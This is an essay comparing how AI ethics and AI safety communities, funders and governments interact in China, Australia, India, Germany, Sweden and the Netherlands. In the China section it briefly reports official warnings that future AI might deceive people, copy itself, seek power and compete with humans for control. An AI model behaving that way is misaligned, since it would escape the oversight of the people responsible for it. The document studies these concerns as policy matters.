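Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for an American think tank, argues that this makes the Chinese debate different in kind. Chinese officials weigh speed against control, rather than against safety as Americans do. Their most immediate worry is that AI could weaken the party's command of information. In a September 2026 essay on six kinds of AI risk, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, began with hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest.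 Other parts of the government want AI everywhere as soon as possible, and aim for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030.

China's official policy nevertheless addresses the risk of losing control of AI. A 2024 framework overseen by the country's internet regulator warned that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added that AI's intelligence could make a sudden leap. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Lee responded by asking whose control Xi meant.

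Such warnings have not made extreme risk the main priority. China's first national standards on AI security focused on current harms, according to *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety. A large state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of AI but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to issue #24.

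### What leaders in both countries say about extreme risk

For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by technical and political leaders in both countries. In China, they first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then added terms they came across, such as "existential risk" and "alignment" in Chinese. They prioritized officials and professors at institutions that advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. They used a similar method for the United States, focusing on policymakers and testimony to official bodies.

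The Chinese and American quotations have a lot in common. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to uranium, which humanity might have been better off never discovering. In the United States, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told senators that a powerful AI without safeguards might threaten all of humanity.

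Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they could not have found that Chinese leaders dismiss those risks. They call their method subjective and say they didn't set out to describe disagreement about how likely the risks are. Their study shows that influential people in China had expressed fear of extreme risks by 2024, but not how many had or whether they meant it. They also left out bias and fairness, so their study doesn't compare the ethics and safety camps.

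Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, companies must be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. They must also suspend anyone who asks for illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day. American readers would assign these rules to different fields, but a Chinese company has to follow both.

GCSP's opinion piece *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), published two years later, lists four dangers that worry governments in many countries: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It doesn't list discrimination, perhaps because governments with very different politics may agree more easily about catastrophes than about the rights of their own citizens.

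### A research field inside universities

Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI has grown quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month over the six months before May 2024, and identified 11 key research groups. Concordia's latest report, from July 2026, found 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The report counted 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The first paper count is a monthly average and the later ones are for single months, but that difference can't explain such a large increase.

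AI safety research in China receives very little charitable money. An essayist quoted in EconoTimes said independent safety researchers there had "basically no money", though nobody has published a total. Foreign donors can't easily fund it, because Chinese law makes foreign nonprofits register an office or work through a Chinese partner whose bank account handles the funds. Without donors on the scale of Coefficient Giving, China still developed a large technical literature on AI safety, though not a separate network of nonprofits. The growth of that literature is evidence against the strongest form of the philanthropy explanation.

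The podcast host Nathan Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and reported the same pattern in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. He found safety researchers working in universities, with ordinary academic careers. When he asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues compared their p(doom) over lunch, the professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that. Labenz kept his contacts anonymous, and one professor can't represent a field. But the answer suggests that Chinese researchers can work on the safety camp's problems without adopting its social habits.

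Chinese researchers have taken up the problems of the British and American safety field. Labenz attended the launch of a safety centre at Tsinghua where speakers named the London Initiative for Safe AI and a similar centre in Berkeley as models. Researchers there presented work that built on studies by METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025) lists Concordia AI's founder as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in Oxford. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026. Chinese safety research is thus partly an offshoot of the British and American field, which makes China a less independent test of what caused the split.

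### Whether China has two camps

Chinese institutions often deal with both AI ethics and AI safety. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, would be hard to place in either camp in the United States. He directs a centre for AI ethics and governance, and he has also warned that a superintelligent AI might see humans as humans see ants.

Chinese regulators were also working on ethics reviews, child protection and the safety of autonomous agents at about the same time, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The director of Shanghai AI Lab, a leading safety research centre, chairs a new group for AI safety standards, and one of the group's vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the police ministry (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*). China launched its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes,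 a network of existing institutions, at the Paris summit (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees the network as a sign that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* records that speakers at Concordia's forum in Shanghai in July 2026 also came from both sides of the Western divide, including Bengio and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House office that wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. An organiser with no part in the American quarrel can bring the two sides together more easily, though British and American conferences have done so too.

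The loudest Chinese attacks on warnings about AI come from the state and target foreigners. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Gebru and her co-authors had also complained of fearmongering in 2023, but they were arguing for stricter rules for AI companies. The Chinese government wanted to protect its own companies from an American plan to slow them down.

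### What censorship could hide

China may look united because people can't safely organise a public dispute. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that China's approach to governing AI gives little attention to nongovernmental groups and includes no firm promises about rights. This restricts AI ethics more than AI safety. A Chinese professor can publish on how to keep an AI under control, which Xi also says he wants, but one who studied how police use face recognition on Uyghurs would risk a career or worse.

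In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how algorithms at China's food-delivery companies pushed riders to speed and run red lights. The article caused an outcry, and regulators later told companies to ease the pressure on riders. But in 2021 police detained Chen Guojiang, who had organised riders in Beijing to help one another, and held him for almost a year. China thus has people who share the ethics camp's concerns, and its government sometimes acts on those concerns, but it doesn't let those people build an independent movement.

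Self-censorship makes private opinion hard to judge as well. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) discusses a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that spread widely in September 2026. Liu wondered whether superhuman AI would lead to communism or to a society in which a few technology companies owned nearly everything. After a few words about the communist future, Liu broke off for fear of the censors. The post discusses superhuman AI, lost jobs and corporate power together, without treating any of them as a distraction from the others. One post can't show that others share Liu's views, but it is a reminder that published Chinese opinion leaves things out.

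Censorship in China could explain why the ethics and safety camps don't insult each other, but it is a weaker explanation for why ethics reviews and agent safety go before the same officials. The authorities had no obvious need to combine the two to prevent public hostility. More likely reasons are that Chinese has one word for safety and security, and that the Communist Party wants to oversee both.

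### Literatures, organisations and hostility in the two countries

The literatures on AI ethics and AI safety probably don't need English-language media to stay separate. Chinese researchers have built a recognisable body of work on the safety of advanced AI, much of it on technical subjects that give them no reason to cite research on discrimination. Without co-authorship figures by country, it is unclear how often they write with ethics researchers. Many of them build on Western papers, so they may have joined an international literature that was already divided.

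France has separate organisations for AI ethics and AI safety, while China mostly doesn't, although China has far stronger labs. This is the clearest evidence against lab location as the cause of the split. The French ethics and safety organisations have different origins and funders, and the main safety group depended on foreign donors and a student association rather than a local company. In China, universities and government bodies do most of the work that nonprofits do in San Francisco and London.

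Open hostility between the camps is much less visible in France and China than in the United States and Britain, so having AI developers nearby is evidently not enough to start a public fight. The evidence doesn't show that speaking another language prevents one, because the lack of a fight could also have other causes. The French safety camp has few resources for a public fight, with seven staff at its main organisation, and Chinese critics of AI who wanted one would face censorship.

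## Countries that have the language or the movement but no leading lab

Australia, India, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands have no frontier AI developer. Australia and India have large English-language newspapers. People in the other three countries argue about politics in their own languages, but many read English easily, and all three countries have effective altruist or rationalist groups. If nearby labs caused the split between AI ethics and AI safety, none of these five countries should have it. If English-language media caused it, Australia and India should have the worst quarrels. If the rationalist and effective altruist networks caused it, the three European countries should have separate safety camps.

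A split between AI ethics and AI safety in one of these countries might also be imported from the United States. Researchers in Melbourne and Gothenburg read the same posts as researchers in Boston, and they can take sides in an American dispute without having one at home. In a local split, people would argue over local money, laws or software, whereas in an imported one they would mostly repeat American names and documents. An imported split would also probably start soon after the open letters of 2023.

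These are some of the best-known organisations in each country, with the year each one started ("by 2023" means that it was already active then):

| Country | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Digital Rights Watch (2016), Gradient Institute (2018), ADM+S research centre (2020) | Good Ancestors (by 2023), Australians for AI Safety (2023) |
| India | Internet Freedom Foundation (2016), Centre for Responsible AI in Madras (2023) | No well-known independent group |
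| Germany | AlgorithmWatch (2016) | KIRA Center (by 2023) |
| Sweden | WASP-HS research programme (2019) | Global Challenges Foundation (2012) |
| Netherlands | Bits of Freedom (2000) | Existential Risk Observatory (2021), PauseAI (2023) |

### Australia's own scandal

The Australian ethics camp had a domestic scandal to work on. From July 2015 to November 2019, the federal government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. It spread a person's income from tax records evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year and live on benefits in the second half. Spread over 26 fortnights, her wages would come to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$1,000 every time she truthfully reported earning nothing. The government would demand money from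 her unless she could explain the difference.

The government had no legal basis for this. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The judge put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. It will pay A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million the court approved in 2021.

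Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic and involved no frontier lab. Its victims complained mainly that the debts were false and illegal, and they didn't have to show that the scheme treated one group worse than another. Australians could therefore learn to distrust automated decisions without borrowing much from American civil-rights law.

In Australia, public money pays for much of the research on automated decision-making. According to the Australian Research Council's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2019), the centre (ADM+S) received A$31.8 million over seven years. The safety camp is smaller and depends more on foreign money. Its main organisation, Good Ancestors, spends about 80% of its effort on AI safety and has ties to Effective Altruism Australia through its chief executive, Greg Sadler. Good Ancestors received two grants worth $582,000,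 according to Open Philanthropy's *Good Ancestors Policy Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy*, and Britain's AI Security Institute paid for some of its research. The charity complained in an appeal for donations that Australia lacks major philanthropists and that most international funders concentrate on the United States.

### How the quarrel reached Australia

The dispute reached Australia in May 2023 with the one-sentence statement on AI and extinction. Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war* (2023) quoted Tim Miller, co-director of a centre for AI and digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, and Simon Goldstein, an Australian Catholic University researcher who had signed the statement. Miller called the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics "ridiculous". Goldstein replied that AI, unlike those dangers, was completely unregulated.

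The article introduced Gebru and Mitchell as leaders of the opposition and reproduced a post in which Bender mocked "AI bros". Its only Australian example of harm was Robodebt. The dispute it described was otherwise American, and it reached readers in the way the media explanation predicts.

Australians for AI Safety published its first letter that July. According to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously*, a 2023 post on the campaign, it asked the industry minister, Ed Husic, to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, deal with them alongside known risks, work with other countries and support safety research. Local effective altruists helped organise submissions to the government. In the group's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, Sadler complained that Husic had dismissed such risks as "darkly negative". The campaign's dispute was with a minister,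 and it had no evident quarrel with Australian ethics researchers.

Since then the two camps have asked for increasingly similar things. In March 2025 the campaign called for a national AI safety institute and a law with mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, according to *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*. Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) also called for separate AI legislation, because of harms in workplaces and society. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *EFA calls for urgent legislative action on AI safety* uses the other camp's term, "safety", although the dangers it lists include biased algorithms and privacy violations.

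However, similar demands don't amount to a shared campaign. None of the seven supporters quoted in the March 2025 announcement came from a digital-rights group. A follow-up letter in May did attract Terry Flew, who studies digital media at the University of Sydney, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*. Good Ancestors names churches, unions, and animal and youth advocates as allies, but no digital-rights organisations. These lists are selective and may omit other supporters.

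Cooperation between the two camps is clearer among researchers. *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (Nickels, 2024) reports that the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, of ADM+S, helped organise the first such forum, in Sydney. The speakers included Kasirzadeh, who later studied how to bridge the fields, and Ryan Kidd of the safety training programme MATS. Open Philanthropy, an American safety donor, gave $20,000 for the forum through the Gradient Institute, an Australian ethics organisation, as recorded in *Gradient Institute Australian AI Safety Forum*. The grant was much smaller than the public grant to ADM+S, but it helped pay for the two camps to meet.

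People at the forum could disagree about extinction. When five experts gave short opinions on whether AI poses an existential threat, three said no, including Aaron Snoswell, another ADM+S researcher who took part in the forum. Shafiabady was one of the two who said yes. Simon Coghlan, a Melbourne ethicist who also said no, warned that speculation about superintelligence could distract from biased decisions and lost jobs. Yet in the University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, Coghlan and a colleague described both camps by name and concluded that both "raise issues worth pondering". The Ethics Centre, a Sydney charity, has gone further and published an argument that governments are neglecting the loss of human control over AI (The Ethics Centre).

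Australia's government has put AI ethics and AI safety in one institution. When it announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, Nicholas Davis of the Human Technology Institute welcomed the new body and asked it to draw on the experience of people most at risk from faulty systems (UTS, 2025). Weatherall (2026) reports in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* that the institute's head, Kate Conroy, plans to deal with immediate harms as well as frontier risks. Weatherall thought the institute's funding of A$29.4 million over four years might be too little. Britain, by contrast, had narrowed its institute's remit.

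Australia therefore had separate organisations and a brief, largely imported fight, followed by more cooperation than the media explanation would predict. The camps may get along partly because they have less to fight over. No local lab offers safety researchers high salaries, and the safety camp has far less money than the publicly funded researchers it would have to displace. They still disagree. *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum* (2026), by an engineer who attended that year's forum, describes debates over priorities and the scale of particular risks, but also a willingness to examine the evidence together.

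### Whether the labels fit India

Indian debates don't divide neatly into AI ethics and AI safety. In February 2026, at an international summit in Delhi, Urvashi Aneja of the research group Digital Futures Lab helped launch a safety network for poorer countries. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Aneja argued that companies and governments were quickly putting AI into critical services in places with weak institutions and deep inequalities. The network calls this a safety problem, though an American listener would probably consider it an ethics problem.

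Another group has built ASTRA, a database of 37 types of risk for Indian conditions. In Digital Watch's *Building Trustworthy AI Foundations and Practical Pathways*, one of ASTRA's presenters defined risk as an aviation engineer might, by the likelihood and severity of a bad outcome, and complained that global frameworks don't account for India's many languages and poor internet connections. If a medical chatbot gave good advice in English but dangerous advice in Bhojpuri, it would both fail to do what its makers intended and treat one group worse than another, so calling it only a safety problem or only an ethics problem would add nothing.

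Other Indian critics start with the government or with colonial history. Tech Policy Press' *India's Global AI Pitch Masks a Troubling Reality at Home* warns about surveillance and discrimination against religious minorities under Narendra Modi. *Navigating India's AI Governance Framework* (2025), from the Delhi think tank SPRF, compares the way AI companies gather data and knowledge to the extraction of wealth under colonial rule. Singh and Vale's *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, questions the usual use of "existential risk" to describe dystopian futures. Singh and Vale have affiliations in Edinburgh and Leiden, so criticism on behalf of poorer countries can also come through Western institutions.

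In India, existential risk in the usual sense is often treated as other people's concern. *AI*, a column in the Goan newspaper The Navhind Times, describes it as an academic reaction to Silicon Valley, led by people such as Hinton, Russell and Tegmark. India, by contrast, is trying to spread AI through its economy and public services.

Funding is also divided differently in India. The Internet Freedom Foundation, which challenges police face recognition, relies on donations from Indians. Google gave $1 million towards the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Indian law tightly restricts foreign donations to nonprofits, which makes it harder for American donors to build an AI safety movement there. In January 2025, the government announced an AI safety institute made up of a network of existing institutions.

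There is no well-documented fight between Indian ethics and safety researchers, but that is weak evidence of harmony. Outsiders know the Indian debate mostly through English-language writing and summits, where organisers choose the speakers, and arguments in Hindi or Tamil could look different. India also lacks a prominent safety camp for ethics researchers to attack, which may be why its English-language press has not produced an American-style quarrel.

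An account of the Delhi summit from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute expresses hope that future summits will keep widening the meaning of "safety", for instance to include children's right to know when they are talking to a machine.

### German watchdogs and a review from Karlsruhe

AlgorithmWatch, the best-known German organisation concerned with present harms, began in Berlin in 2016. In 2018, it and the Open Knowledge Foundation asked Germans to request their records from the German credit agency SCHUFA and donate copies. More than 2,000 people did, and journalists used the records to look for mistakes in SCHUFA's secret scores. The campaign depended on the legal right to see one's own data. AlgorithmWatch gets most of its money from foundations, several of them German.

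Governments were also paying for research on AI ethics well before 2023. Times Higher Education's *New research alliance cements global split on AI ethics* (2019) reports that public funders in Germany, France and Japan set aside €7.4 million for joint projects on subjects including fair data and avoiding bias by sex and age. The "split" in its headline was between Europe and Japan on one side and the United States and China on the other.

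German safety groups have closer ties to effective altruism. Effective altruists started the Foundational Research Institute in Switzerland. It worked in Berlin for several years, then moved to London around 2020 and became the Center on Long-Term Risk. A newer think tank, the KIRA Center, is based in Berlin. In November 2023 its founder, Daniel Privitera, and Yoshua Bengio argued in *Time* that societies need not choose between progress, safety and democratic control of AI. German donors also help fund CeSIA in France.

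AlgorithmWatch and KIRA are not known for fighting publicly or campaigning together. They may have argued or cooperated in ways that left little public record.

Germany does have a home-grown critique of the safety camp's arguments, apart from the Naumann Foundation's complaint about imported fears. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), mostly working at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with money from the federal research ministry, examined the assumptions behind academic writing on existential risk. In September 2024 they searched two databases of scholarly publications and found 233 results. They removed duplicates and papers that barely dealt with the subject, which left 81, all in English. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They had several complaints:

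- **Vague definitions.** Many papers compared AI with people, then moved from existing systems to conscious or self-aware machines without explaining how one would turn into the other.
- **False precision.** Many calculated probabilities for events that nobody can yet measure. One, for example, gave human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving within a few years.
- **Missing conditions.** Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which AI depends.

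Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are too speculative to deserve priority from policymakers, who should look at how companies and governments use AI now.

The complaint about missing conditions is the most useful, because a shortage of chips could delay a catastrophe that seems close in theory. But it depends heavily on which sources the researchers read, since some of the safety camp's best-known forecasts, published on its own forums and websites, are mainly about computing power. The complaint about consciousness also misses the camp's usual argument, which is that an AI needs only great ability and the wrong goals to cause a catastrophe.

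Events have weakened another part of the critique. Bareis and colleagues approvingly cite an argument that slower hardware growth and falling research productivity count against runaway progress. But according to *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum*, an Australian research group had reported by July 2026 that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete had doubled every six months since 2024. This shows that capabilities kept growing quickly, though it doesn't prove that people will lose control of AI.

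The critique has German authors and German funding, but most of the people it criticises are American. It opens with the 2023 letters, SB 1047 and Elon Musk, and it repeats Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL argument. It also credits Thiel, Andreessen and JD Vance with moving existential risk to the centre of American policy, although at least Andreessen and Vance did the opposite.

Germans still had reasons to join the debate, since an imported argument could affect them once European officials adopted it. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the German president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later the Commission appointed Bengio to help draft its code of practice for AI companies.

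### A Swedish essay about a mostly American quarrel

Sweden has had people and rich donors on both sides for years. On the safety side, the Swedish investor László Szombatfalvy set up the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm in 2012. In 2015 it published a report with Oxford researchers that included AI among twelve threats to civilisation. On the ethics side, the Wallenberg foundations began funding WASP-HS, a large university programme on AI's effects on people and society, in 2019. Bostrom and Tegmark are also Swedish, but they became famous for their work on AI at Oxford and MIT.

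Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, wrote about the quarrel in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He acknowledges that he is mostly on the safety side. He begins with Scott Aaronson, an American computer scientist who joined OpenAI for a year in 2022 and was surprised to learn that the two communities "despise each other".

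Häggström found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, though he had expected equal hostility on both sides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later count of confrontational papers supports his finding. But the camp with less money has more reason to complain about competition, so the imbalance doesn't show who is at fault.

Häggström then asks whether attention to AI safety leaves less for AI ethics. It does if total attention is fixed, but both fields can grow if warnings about extinction make people take AI's dangers more seriously in general. He cites a study by Grunewald that found interest in AI ethics rose after the letters of 2023, and an experiment by Friedrich in which reading about AI safety made people more willing to support work on ethical problems. He accepts that neither settles the question. Hoes and Gilardi have since found broadly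 similar results in larger experiments.

The essay is less convincing about motives. Häggström thinks ethics researchers rarely give good reasons for dismissing existential risk, so he looks for psychological explanations. Some may have joked about the *Terminator* films so often that they came to believe the subject was silly. Others may see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so struggle with a danger that would kill everyone. However, a researcher who declined to debate a forecast because she thought no available evidence could settle it would have a reason, even if it was a bad one.

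Häggström also criticises his own side. He has used longtermist arguments, but now thinks that talk of people living millions of years from now makes the danger sound less urgent than it is. He criticises Gebru and Torres more severely, because they quoted Hinton as saying that superhuman AI was a more serious threat than bias but left out the end of his sentence, where he said that bias needed urgent attention.

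Almost all of this dispute took place in North America or Britain, or on English-language platforms. One of Häggström's examples came from Joanna Bryson, who teaches technology ethics in Berlin, but she had posted it in English on Twitter. The only clash from his own experience is a panel debate in October 2023 with Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in northern Sweden who had led WASP-HS. Both were local, but they debated whether an AI takeover was a real danger, not Swedish grants or software.

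Sweden had government software to argue about, a fraud-detection program at the social insurance agency. In 2024, a few months after Häggström's essay came out, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports found that the program disproportionately singled out women, low earners and people with foreign backgrounds. A single debate can't show whether Swedish researchers are generally hostile to one another, and Häggström didn't set out to survey them. He ends the essay by calling on both camps to unite against people who want to build AI as fast as possible.

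### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch ethics camp formed in response to a failure of the state. The Dutch tax authority pays working parents much of the cost of childcare in advance. For years it demanded the whole year's benefit back over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials labelled some of them fraudsters and refused to let them pay in instalments.

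From 2013 the tax authority also used a self-learning program to decide whose claims to check. It scored each application for risk of error and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who didn't learn why the program had picked them. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores. The data protection authority had already found that the tax authority was keeping unnecessary records of the dual nationality of about 1.4 million people, and later fined it €2.75 million.

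Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000. By 2025 roughly 70,000 people had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month.

The software made a cruel system worse by helping to choose its victims, but it was only part of the cause. The harsh repayment rules came from the law, and judges upheld them for years. In one of the best-known cases, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they suspected a single childminding agency.

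The scandal was almost entirely domestic. Two members of parliament and journalists from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL uncovered it, working mostly in Dutch. In a separate case in February 2020, privacy groups and the trade union federation FNV persuaded a court in The Hague to stop SyRI, a system that combined government records to look for welfare fraud. They won on the European right to private life rather than on anything like disparate impact. Since 2023 the state has paid the data protection authority to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, starting with €1 million a year.

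In the Dutch safety camp, Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in 2021 to inform the public about threats to humanity. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. Neither group had a frontier lab nearby, but the Netherlands had an unusually large effective altruist community for its size. Both groups also addressed people abroad from the start. PauseAI held its first protest outside a Microsoft office in Brussels, and in July 2023 Barten and Meindertsma argued in *Time* for a pause. PauseAI relies on volunteers and donations, and neither group has had as much money as large American safety organisations.

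Bits of Freedom and Amnesty mostly confront Dutch ministries and the police, while PauseAI wants to stop companies in California and elsewhere. They therefore rarely compete for the same officials or victories, which could keep them apart without making them enemies. No fight or joint campaign between them is well known, though a systematic search of Dutch newspapers and social media might find both. PauseAI's campaign spread from the Netherlands to France, Britain and the United States within about a year, so influence has not travelled only from America to Europe.

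## Whether the explanations can be separated

The United States and Britain both have nearly all the proposed causes of the split: rich donors, frontier labs, many rationalists and effective altruists, laws against unequal outcomes and an English-language press. Comparing them with a country that has none of these can't show which one matters, because the absence of a split there would fit all five explanations equally well.

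### Nine countries and five causes

This table compares the countries described so far. "Community" means rationalists and effective altruists, and the last three columns show the layers of the split.

| Country | Donors | Labs | Community | Civil-rights tradition | English-language media | Separate literatures | Separate organisations | Open hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Unknown | Present | Present |
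| Britain | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Unknown | Present | Present |
| France | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Present | Partial |
| China | Absent | Present | Partial | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| Australia | Partial | Absent | Present | Partial | Present | Unknown | Present | Partial |
| India | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Present | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
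| Germany | Partial | Absent | Present | Absent | Partial | Unknown | Present | Partial |
| Sweden | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | Partial | Unknown | Present | Partial |
| Netherlands | Partial | Absent | Present | Absent | Partial | Unknown | Present | Absent |

Every entry in the literatures column is "unknown" because nobody has measured co-authorship country by country. In the hostility column, "absent" means only that no dispute is well known, and "partial" covers anything from a single debate to a dispute imported from America. Many other entries are debatable. For example, someone else might mark Germany's civil-rights tradition as partial because EU law bans indirect discrimination.

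Five causes, each either present or absent, allow 32 combinations. The nine countries cover six of these if "partial" counts as present and eight if it counts as absent. At least 24 combinations therefore have no example, including frontier labs and an English-language press without the other three causes.

France and China differ only in donors if "partial" counts as present, and only in labs if it counts as absent. Comparing them could therefore seem to test either the philanthropy explanation or the lab-location explanation, depending on how one classifies Mistral and a few foreign grants.

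The table still helps rule out simple claims. Rich donors support both camps in Sweden, China has strong labs, the Netherlands has an unusually large effective altruist community, and India has large English-language newspapers. None of these countries has a quarrel like the American one, so none of these four causes seems to be enough alone. The civil-rights tradition is fully present only in the United States, so its effect can't be tested in a second country.

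It is harder to find out whether a cause is necessary, because that would take a country where the camps are openly hostile but the cause is absent. Britain comes closest, since it has the hostility but only part of the American civil-rights tradition. It also has the donors, labs, forums and English-language newspapers, so it can't show whether the camps would have fought without them.

The nine cases are also not independent. The anthropologist Edward Tylor had counted customs across hundreds of societies when Francis Galton pointed out to him in the 1880s that neighbouring societies might share a custom because one had copied it from another. People who work on AI copy each other much faster. If a country imported the quarrel from the United States, treating it as separate evidence would count the American quarrel twice.

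### What Britain and Australia can show

Countries that share most of the causes make better comparisons. Britain and Australia both have English-language newspapers, laws against indirect discrimination, and more effective altruists per head than the United States. The clearest difference is that London has Google DeepMind, while Australia has no frontier lab. Both countries have separate ethics and safety organisations, but the quarrel between the two fields in Australia in 2023 was brief and mostly about Americans.

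It seems safe to conclude that a country can have separate organisations without a frontier lab, and that English-language newspapers and a fairly dense effective altruist community together are not enough to sustain a quarrel.

DeepMind may not have made the difference, because the two countries also differ in other ways. The British safety camp is nearly two decades older and has received far more money from donors, partly because donors like to fund groups near labs. Britain also has about three and a half times as many respondents in the effective altruism survey, and a quarrel may need a minimum number of people rather than a minimum share of the population. The two governments also gave their AI institutes different remits.

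The comparison would be much stronger if a frontier developer opened a large research centre in Sydney. Researchers could then compare Australia before and after the opening, and use New Zealand to check for changes that were happening anyway.

### How the causes feed one another

The causes also produce each other. A confounder is a factor that produces both the supposed cause and the effect, and so makes them appear linked. A mediator is a factor through which an earlier cause works. The history of AI safety has plenty of both:

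1. Forum members persuaded donors. Tallinn became interested in AI risk after reading Yudkowsky, and people in effective altruism helped win over Karnofsky.
2. Donors and forum members helped to start labs. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round. Bankman-Fried led a later round of $580 million, as Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, reports.
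3. The labs hired safety researchers and made their own founders and staff rich.
4. Those founders and staff now plan to give much of their wealth away, and some of it will probably go to AI safety.

The rationalist community confounds estimates of philanthropy's effect on the split, because it produced both the donors' interest and some of the organisations they funded. Money is also a mediator, since any effect the community had on the split would have come partly through that funding.

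### Lab money that returns as donations

The last link in the chain is new and may be very large. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Forbes then estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, making the combined pledge worth about $21 billion. By March a new funding round had raised the pledge's value to nearly $38 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. At the price of November's share sale, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to Pollard's (2026) *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

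Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, and it matches employees' share donations with its own shares. Many of its about 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. Existing donors also have a stake in the company's success. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson.

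Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety. Some of the pledges Transformer describes are not binding, and the shares could lose value. Pollard found that charities for the world's poor and for animals were also preparing for the money. But a small part would be enough to change the field. One percent of the founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in all of 2026.

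The donors' social ties make some gifts to AI safety likely. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, has written that its employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, groups that run tests or do alignment research are more likely to benefit than groups such as PauseAI and MIRI.

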